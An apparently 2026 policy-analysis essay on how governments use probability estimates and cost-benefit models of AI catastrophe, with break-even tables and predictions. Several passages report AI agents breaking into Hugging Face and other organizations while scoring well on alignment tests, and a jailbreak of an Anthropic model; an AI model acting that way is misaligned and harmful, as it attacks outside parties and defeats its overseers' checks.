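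Sanger and Volz compare the response with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Cheney held that the government had to act on even a remote chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon, because the consequences would be so severe. Twenty-five years later, an estimate ten times as high for AI catastrophe produced almost no action from the White House. In neither case did the size of the probability alone determine whether the government acted. Cheney's government wanted to act after seeing thousands of people killed.

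Some officials may have taken the warnings more seriously than they let on. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president", and that policies had changed or been dropped after technology executives called the president.

### The figure and the events around it

Figures similar to ">10%" had been public for years before Congress reacted in September 2026. The survey that Jones cites appeared in 2024, and Hinton had been giving odds of 10 to 20 percent since at least that year. Neither led to a similar reaction, so a number of this size was not enough by itself.

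Much of the legislation was also under way before Hubinger posted. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters in July that his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address catastrophic risks. Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits the same month. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors in the week of the resignation, but the legislature must have written it earlier.

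Legislators meanwhile had other reasons to worry. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three disclosures in the seven weeks before Coxon resigned: OpenAI's systems had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's had broken into three organizations, and Meta's had broken into another company. More than 1,000 computer scientists had also signed a letter asking the industry to slow down. Some of the members of Congress who gave specific reasons for concern mentioned the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley demanded details about the Hugging Face attack, and Representative Josh Gottheimer called it "a real warning sign".

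Earlier, in April 2026, officials also responded to what a particular system could do. According to Carpenter, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in leading banks to discuss Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos.

The figure may still have contributed to the response. Sanger and Volz open their article with "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization", so they, at least, gave it prominence. It also came from someone inside a leading company, which may have made it more persuasive than a survey of strangers. But the figure, the resignation and the news coverage all arrived within a few days, so no comparison can isolate the figure's effect. The earlier silence shows only that the number was not enough on its own to draw a response.

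### Numbers in the record from October to December

On October 5, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the risk in the worst case. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know". Dwyer added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the response "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

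Dwyer's argument is better than it sounded, because if every plausible probability leads to the same decision, nobody needs to know which one is right. A break-even calculation can settle a question without a precise estimate in the same way. But the argument works only if the company would make the same decision at 1 percent as at 20 percent. Dwyer said developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can control it. A legislator could reasonably ask what counts as an extremely strong case, which is difficult to answer without some idea of how much risk would remain.

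A numerical estimate of catastrophe risk would probably not have changed the bills Menin was considering. She had already introduced them when she called the hearing to discuss them, and they included whistleblower protections and third-party approval of AI systems. A high estimate would have helped her argue for the bills, and a low one would have been hard to believe from a company selling AI systems.

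Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, also testified before the council at the hearing, under subpoena. A month later, Gan's paper used the project's 75 percent figure in its formal model. According to Gioino, Kokotajlo emphasized that companies are bad at noticing when their safety work has failed. He said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests.

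Senator Bernie Sanders gave the fullest collection of estimates in a Senate speech on December 2. He quoted Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Christiano's 50 percent, along with warnings without figures from company executives. He also quoted Hubinger's sentence about killing all humans but left out Hubinger's 10 percent estimate. Sanders said he was not an expert and was relying on people who were.

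Sanders used the estimates to support a bill he had already introduced, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place. He plans to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). In Boswell's terms, this is substantiating use, in which expert findings back a particular claim in a dispute. The speech is therefore poor evidence that an estimate changed his mind, though this does not make the experts wrong or the bill unwise.

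The text of the speech cites no formal model. It includes neither Jones's share of GDP nor his pandemic comparison, though either would have suited Sanders's case. News coverage from October to early December seems to show no other official citing a formal model of AI catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that none did, because reporters often leave out technical sources that a committee report or staff memo would include, and some discussions took place in private. In September, Sanders planned a closed briefing for senators with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

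Companies may eventually have to produce more estimates. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger risk-assessment requirements that also cover models used only inside AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a risk assessment need not contain a probability. A more demanding proposal from the AI Futures Project would cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, and have outside assessors judge compliance. The assessors would then need an estimate every month, much as Congress needs estimates from CBO, but would have far less evidence to base it on.

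### What analyses of AI rules have counted

Governments have estimated the economic effects of some AI rules, but those estimates did not cover catastrophes. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency assessed a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job applicants. It estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.5bn in the first year. It expected one large benefit, lower losses from cybercrime, to grow from $1.5bn in the first year to more than $60bn a year after a decade. It did not put a dollar value on the intended benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as preventing software from wrongly turning people down for jobs or loans.

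Business groups repeated the $3.5bn figure, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency about costs in April 2025. The next month, the agency's board narrowed the rules to cover software that replaces human decisions but not software that only assists with them. Staff estimated that this change cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834m to $143m and exempted about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered.

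The cost estimate probably helped the critics, since it came from the agency itself. But companies had opposed the rules from the start, and one board member thought the draft went beyond the agency's legal powers, so the board might have narrowed it anyway. The staff could show how much money the change saved but had no comparable figure for the protection that people lost.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that dealt more directly with catastrophe. It would require developers of the most powerful AI models to report regularly on their training, security and safety tests. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It justified the rule on national defense grounds and did not estimate how much the reports would reduce any danger.

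A break-even calculation would have been easy. At $100 an hour, the reports would cost $500,000 a year, so they would break even if they cut the yearly chance of a $1,000bn disaster by one in two million. Officials could claim a reduction that small for almost any useful rule, so the calculation would have shown that the reports cost little, but not that they worked. The department never finalized the rule, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

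That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable models, without putting a dollar value on the security this would provide. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries, but didn't put a dollar value on those harms. Both administrations seem to have decided without a published estimate of net benefits.

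### Carpenter's proposal for priced scenarios

In August 2026, Carpenter and two co-authors proposed an AI version of the Treasury's yearly data call, in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, which already comes close to the subject of AI, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

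The essay makes a good practical case. The terrorism program costs between $4m and $7m a year, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market. Writing the scenarios could also help planners notice a weakness and fix it before anyone has priced it.

Carpenter and his co-authors recognize that an AI disaster might be global and might set off others, but they reply that insurers already estimate losses from similar events without AI, such as large cyberattacks. These methods work well for a failed cloud provider, where losses depend on what stops working and for how long, regardless of who caused it. A permanent loss of human control is a poor fit, because insurers only estimate what they would have to pay and there might be nobody left to file a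 claim. The proposal therefore suits smaller disasters better than the ones Hubinger and Sanders discussed.

The essay also points out that terrorism insurance seemed unworkable in late 2001 and is now a thriving business. But that business depends partly on the federal government's promise to share the largest losses. Insurers have learned to produce loss estimates every year, and no large attack has yet tested their accuracy.

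Carpenter and his co-authors expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible disasters. The Treasury's version leaves out likelihood, so it could not do that. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240bn. A politician could quote a similar figure for AI, and no one could say whether to expect such a loss once in 50 years or once in 50,000. To prevent this, the government would have to add the step from *Dark Speculation* in which underwriters also estimate the probability, though insurers would be much less sure of that number than of the losses.

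## What the evidence predicts for AI catastrophe models

If insurers or economists put a probability on an AI catastrophe, officials would probably treat it much as they have treated estimates of carbon damage, reactor accidents and the cost of proposed laws. This comparison supports five predictions, some more firmly than others. Researchers could check most of them by the end of 2029, after a new president has taken office.

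| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Where no rule or office requires a catastrophe model, officials will mostly use it to support positions they already hold | Fairly high | Case studies find that such models change decisions about as often as officials merely quote them |
| People will repeat one probability or one spending figure without its range | High | Most speeches and news reports that cite an estimate also give its range |
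| Agencies will put a dollar value on compliance costs but not on avoided catastrophe, so published totals will lean against safety rules | High for the missing values, moderate for the totals | Most analyses that price an AI safety rule's costs also price the risk it removes |
| If the government adopts an official figure, people will argue mainly about its probability and discount rate, and a new administration will probably change it | Moderate | The main disputes are about something else, or the figure survives a change of party in the White House almost unchanged |
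| A trusted producer will matter more than a better model | Low to moderate | Officials in both parties adopt a strong model from a producer that one side distrusts |

### When nobody has to use a model

Officials seldom keep using an estimate unless a procedure requires it, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission's retreat from benefit-cost analysis suggests. Politicians who cite an estimate anyway have often already made up their minds. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligent AI on September 3. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent the following week. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that Casar then called the situation an emergency and said Congress must pass the ban. The estimate may have won the ban some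 support, but it came too late to be the reason Casar proposed it.

The best reason for doubt is that an estimate can put a subject on the agenda without any document showing its influence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are critics of such estimates, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that talk of p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe, is driving policy attention "to an unprecedented degree". Critics may overrate the influence of what they criticize, and p(doom) is usually a personal judgment rather than the result of a formal model. But if they are right, the estimates have had some conceptual use that doesn't appear in the public record.

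The prediction also depends on what the law requires. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can report an incident without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, comes closer to requiring a model. According to the commentary newsletter Amuse on X, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, licensed outside organizations would judge whether a developer's safety framework can "hold catastrophic risk to an acceptable level". The requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5bn that have spent at least $10bn on AI development in three years. The assessors would need some way to decide what level of risk is acceptable,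 and if they used a model, it could affect whether a company passes. They could also treat the review as a formality, as some European officials did with impact assessments, and approve every company. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

### How the range gets lost

This has already happened to two of the best-known estimates. Hubinger said "greater than 10%", which is a minimum, so his best guess could be 15 percent or 40. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reported it as "somewhere around a 10% chance". Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent, and The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives the full range in the article but only the upper figure in the headline. Each change suits the piece it appears in, since GZERO Media tells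 readers to keep saving for retirement and The Business Times argues that countries should slow AI down together. But the writers may just have been simplifying.

Readers can forget the conditions attached to a spending figure in the same way. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* explains Jones's work to a general audience by starting with airbags, which cost Americans about $6bn a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2m per life. The example explains well why a government might pay to reduce a small risk. Early on, the article also says that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "a lot more than we are now". Someone who remembers only that would not know that Jones's formula gives optimal spending of zero if the risk is 0.2 percent.

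Unlike a CBO score, an estimate of AI catastrophe risk doesn't have to be a single figure. Sanders kept Hinton's full range in his Senate speech, and the experiments on the public suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly. But Hinton's range covers only his own uncertainty. Officials also need to know how much experts disagree, which one expert's range doesn't show.

### Costs in dollars, benefits in words

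An agency can estimate compliance costs from hours and wages, but it has no probability of catastrophe that it could defend in court. In the latest White House count, eleven rules had a figure for only costs or only benefits, and ten of those lacked the benefits figure. Federal AI policy may widen this gap by focusing on demonstrable harms, since officials cannot demonstrate a disaster that a rule has prevented. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* describes the administration's March 2026 policy framework as having that focus and as skeptical of rules that add compliance burden "without clear payoff".

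However, published costs can also be far too low. The largest cost of a strict rule may be a delay in the benefits of AI. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so if AI would raise it by 1 percent and a rule held that back for a year, the country would lose about $300bn. An estimate based on audits and paperwork leaves out this loss. The total for such a rule would omit both the largest cost and the largest benefit, so nobody could tell whether it was too high or too low. The prediction is more reliable for rules that require only reports and tests, because they cause little delay.

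### A $1bn rule against a $10 trillion loss

Suppose the Commerce Department proposes a rule requiring outside testing of the most capable AI models. The rule would cost $1bn a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, roughly the value of a million lives at the $10m per life that agencies use. To break even, the rule has to cut the yearly probability of the disaster by 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that the department's economists expect the tests to remove a tenth of the risk, and that the experts they consult put the risk anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 a year.

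| Yearly probability without the rule | Cut in probability | Expected yearly benefit | Net of the $1bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $0.1bn | −$0.9bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $0 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $9bn |

Very different short versions could come out of this analysis:

- **The agency's summary:** "The rule would cost $1bn a year. The department could not monetize the reduction in catastrophic risk. Benefits would equal costs if the rule cut the yearly probability of a $10 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points."
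- **A supporter:** "For $1bn a year, we can guard against a $10 trillion catastrophe. The rule pays for itself if it stops one disaster in 10,000 years."
- **An opponent:** "The government's own analysis finds $10bn in costs over a decade and not one dollar of measured benefits."

All three statements could pass a fact-check. The agency leaves out the experts' range because it doesn't trust those estimates, so readers can't see that the rule loses $0.9bn a year at one end and gains $9bn at the other. The supporter makes the required cut in risk sound trivial, but tests that remove a tenth of the risk achieve that cut only if the risk is at least 1 in 1,000 a year. The opponent lets listeners infer from the lack of an estimate that the rule has no benefit.

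The supporter could also take a probability from an expert survey. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Ten percent over five years is about 2.1 percent a year. If the $10 trillion disaster had that annual chance, the rule would have to remove only about a two-hundredth of the risk.

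But the survey defined a catastrophe as any disaster that causes more than $100bn in losses or more than a million deaths. To be worth $1bn a year against a $100bn disaster, the rule would have to cut the yearly probability by one percentage point, which is nearly half of the 2.1 percent. The survey result can therefore make the rule look clearly worthwhile or doubtful, depending on a definition that few listeners will look up.

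### If the government adopts an official figure

People who fought over the social cost of carbon concentrated on the assumptions that changed it most, such as the discount rate. With AI, opponents of an estimate would gain more by attacking the probability of catastrophe. In the $1bn example, moving from the lowest probability to the highest multiplies the benefit by 100. The discount rate matters less because the loss is closer. A $10 trillion loss 20 years from now is worth $6.7 trillion today at a rate of 2 percent and $2.6 trillion at 7 percent, a factor of only 2.6. For climate damage 100 years from now, the present values at those two rates differ by a factor of about 120.

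The discount rate could still become a major dispute if the government counted the generations who would never be born after an extinction. Jones avoids this by showing that his result can hold even if only people alive today count.

An official figure would also probably not last through a change of government. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations "we will only encourage superintelligence". A president who wanted to ban superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar do, would be unlikely to keep a probability chosen by Trump's officials.

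However, the parties have not divided over AI as they have over climate. Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and another bipartisan pair introduced a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down. A figure that both parties helped set might last longer than the carbon values did.

Congress could also write a threshold into law instead of relying on an official estimate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1bn in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Nobody would need a discount rate for a near-term risk, but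 lawyers would argue, without a numerical probability, about how likely a disaster has to be before it is "foreseeable".

### Whose number it is

Most legislators cannot check a model of AI catastrophe, so they judge it partly by who made it. This helps CBO, whose scores both parties use. It may hurt Jones, who is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic. Platypus Economics discloses this and points out that he wrote the papers before joining Anthropic. An opponent who cannot follow his formula can still bring up his employer, even though the formula gives the same answer whoever employs him. GZERO Media already suggests that AI companies benefit from making their products sound all-powerful before they sell shares to the public.

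The reaction to Coxon's warning also suggests that the source matters. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, called it "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". Researchers had testified before, so this is an exaggeration, but it fits the idea that members of Congress were responding more to people than to calculations.

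Trust is hard to separate from quality, though, because CBO earned much of its standing through careful work. Trust also has limits. Congress passed the 2025 tax and spending act despite CBO's score, and the government trusted RAND with its catastrophe assessment, but RAND gave no likelihood for AI. Researchers would learn more from an experiment that showed congressional staff the same AI risk estimate under the name of CBO, a university or an AI company, and separately varied the quality of the method behind it.

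### Decisions made as national security

Most of the evidence behind these predictions comes from agencies that have to publish their reasoning. Officials may make many important decisions about AI differently, as they did in June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. When the company refused, the administration imposed export controls. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

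The account mentions no estimate of costs or benefits. Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." If officials handle most AI risks this way, the predictions about published totals and official figures will rarely apply.

Numbers could still matter in such a system, but they might be test scores. That same month, Trump ordered agencies to develop classified benchmarks to identify and assess the most advanced models. A score above some limit could then trigger a review, much as a benefit-cost ratio above one once let the Army Corps of Engineers recommend a dam. But nobody can challenge a classified benchmark in public the way the railroads and utilities could challenge the Corps's calculations.

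The June episode may also have been an overreaction. Officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's most advanced models. Security experts said this might be impossible, and officials settled for less. They do not seem to have used any stated probability of catastrophe.

A high probability could encourage similar decisions, because it makes almost any measure pass a break-even test. If the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 1 percent a year, a $1bn rule breaks even by removing only a hundredth of the risk. The same low threshold would apply to any other $1bn rule, including badly designed ones, so the estimate would give officials a reason to act but little help in choosing what to do.

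### Disagreement and events

Experts may also disagree more about AI than about carbon, although the figures alone do not show it. A forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent, according to IDM, while Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover on the fastest path at about 50 percent. The official carbon values varied much more in proportion, from $1 to $380.

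Two economists with different carbon values can usually find the assumption that separates them, but this is harder for people who disagree about AI. Carpenter and colleagues point out that climate scientists forecast defined quantities such as sea level, and that drug regulators know what liver damage looks like, whereas nobody can list all the ways AI might cause a disaster. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 and 50 percent may be imagining different events. This makes an AI estimate easier to dismiss as a whole, so officials may use AI catastrophe models even less than the history of carbon values suggests.

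Policymakers may respond mainly to events, which would leave models little influence. In 2023, CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* said that existential risk had "captivated policymakers worldwide". By the 2025 Paris summit, they had moved away from it, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation then brought it back to their attention. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* notes that it took a cybersecurity scare to produce Trump's June order on early government access to new models.

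But incidents can increase officials' interest in modeling, as Three Mile Island increased interest in the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. A serious AI accident could lead officials to look for whatever analysis exists. The prediction that officials will use models mostly symbolically is therefore least reliable in the months after a disaster.

### Staff who read with a language model

Some officials may ask a language model about an analysis instead of reading it. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many policymakers and analysts have begun using commercial models to interpret and even score AI bills, but give no figure. They had six commercial models score AI policies from 0 to 100 on items such as cybersecurity, and compared the results with those of their own system. They report that the commercial models make trade-offs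 less visible than their system does.

Their system is an imperfect standard because it measures how much a policy is about a subject, but not whether the policy promotes or restricts it. They also tested laws and bills, not risk estimates, so they did not find out whether summaries keep an estimate's range. That would be easy to test by having the models summarize several impact analyses and counting how many of the summaries do.

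Kommersant's *ИИ берет издержки на себя* ("AI takes on the costs") describes a pilot of an AI tool at Russia's economy ministry. An official uploads a draft rule and runs a prompt, and in 30 to 40 seconds the tool lists the rule's obligations and estimates their burden. The article mentions no similar tool for benefits. If other governments copy the pilot, compliance costs will become even easier to estimate, while avoided disasters will remain as hard to estimate as before. A Russian business association wants access to the tool so that companies can find and challenge its errors. In the United States, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a concern that agencies using AI may find their decisions harder to explain and defend.

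### Ignoring the models as good judgment

Officials who pay little attention to AI catastrophe models may be right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgment. Car insurers have accident records, and astronomers can combine records with physics to estimate asteroid risk. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for human extinction by AI, so only judgment is left. Narayanan and Kapoor think judgment is not enough for a government, which has to explain its decisions to those they disadvantage, such as companies that would lose access to openly released AI models. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI's progress.

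Officials who barely respond to uncertain estimates are right to some extent, because the weight a new result deserves approaches zero as its uncertainty grows. An official who reads that the risk is 75 percent and hardly changes her mind may be treating a very uncertain number correctly.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes from two longtime critics of environmental doom predictions who claim no expertise in AI. They want officials to examine how a disaster would happen and what assumptions produce the estimated probability of doom. They also think extinction is the wrong test. In their account, a 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more. An official who asked only about extinction would count nuclear war as no risk.

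These are good reasons not to treat "10 percent" as a measurement, but they do not settle whether to adopt the $1bn rule. An official who rejects it because it costs too much is acting as if it would cut the yearly probability by less than 1 in 10,000. She could avoid relying on the probability by choosing measures that are worth having anyway, such as better protection against ordinary cyberattacks, but some rules before Congress make sense only if the catastrophe is a real possibility.

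One way to tell sound judgment from bias is to see whether officials are as skeptical of uncertain numbers that favor their side as of those that don't. The EPA dropped its estimates of health benefits as too uncertain but kept its estimates of companies' savings. Officials who dismiss every probability of an AI catastrophe but accept confident forecasts of AI-driven growth would be applying a similar double standard.
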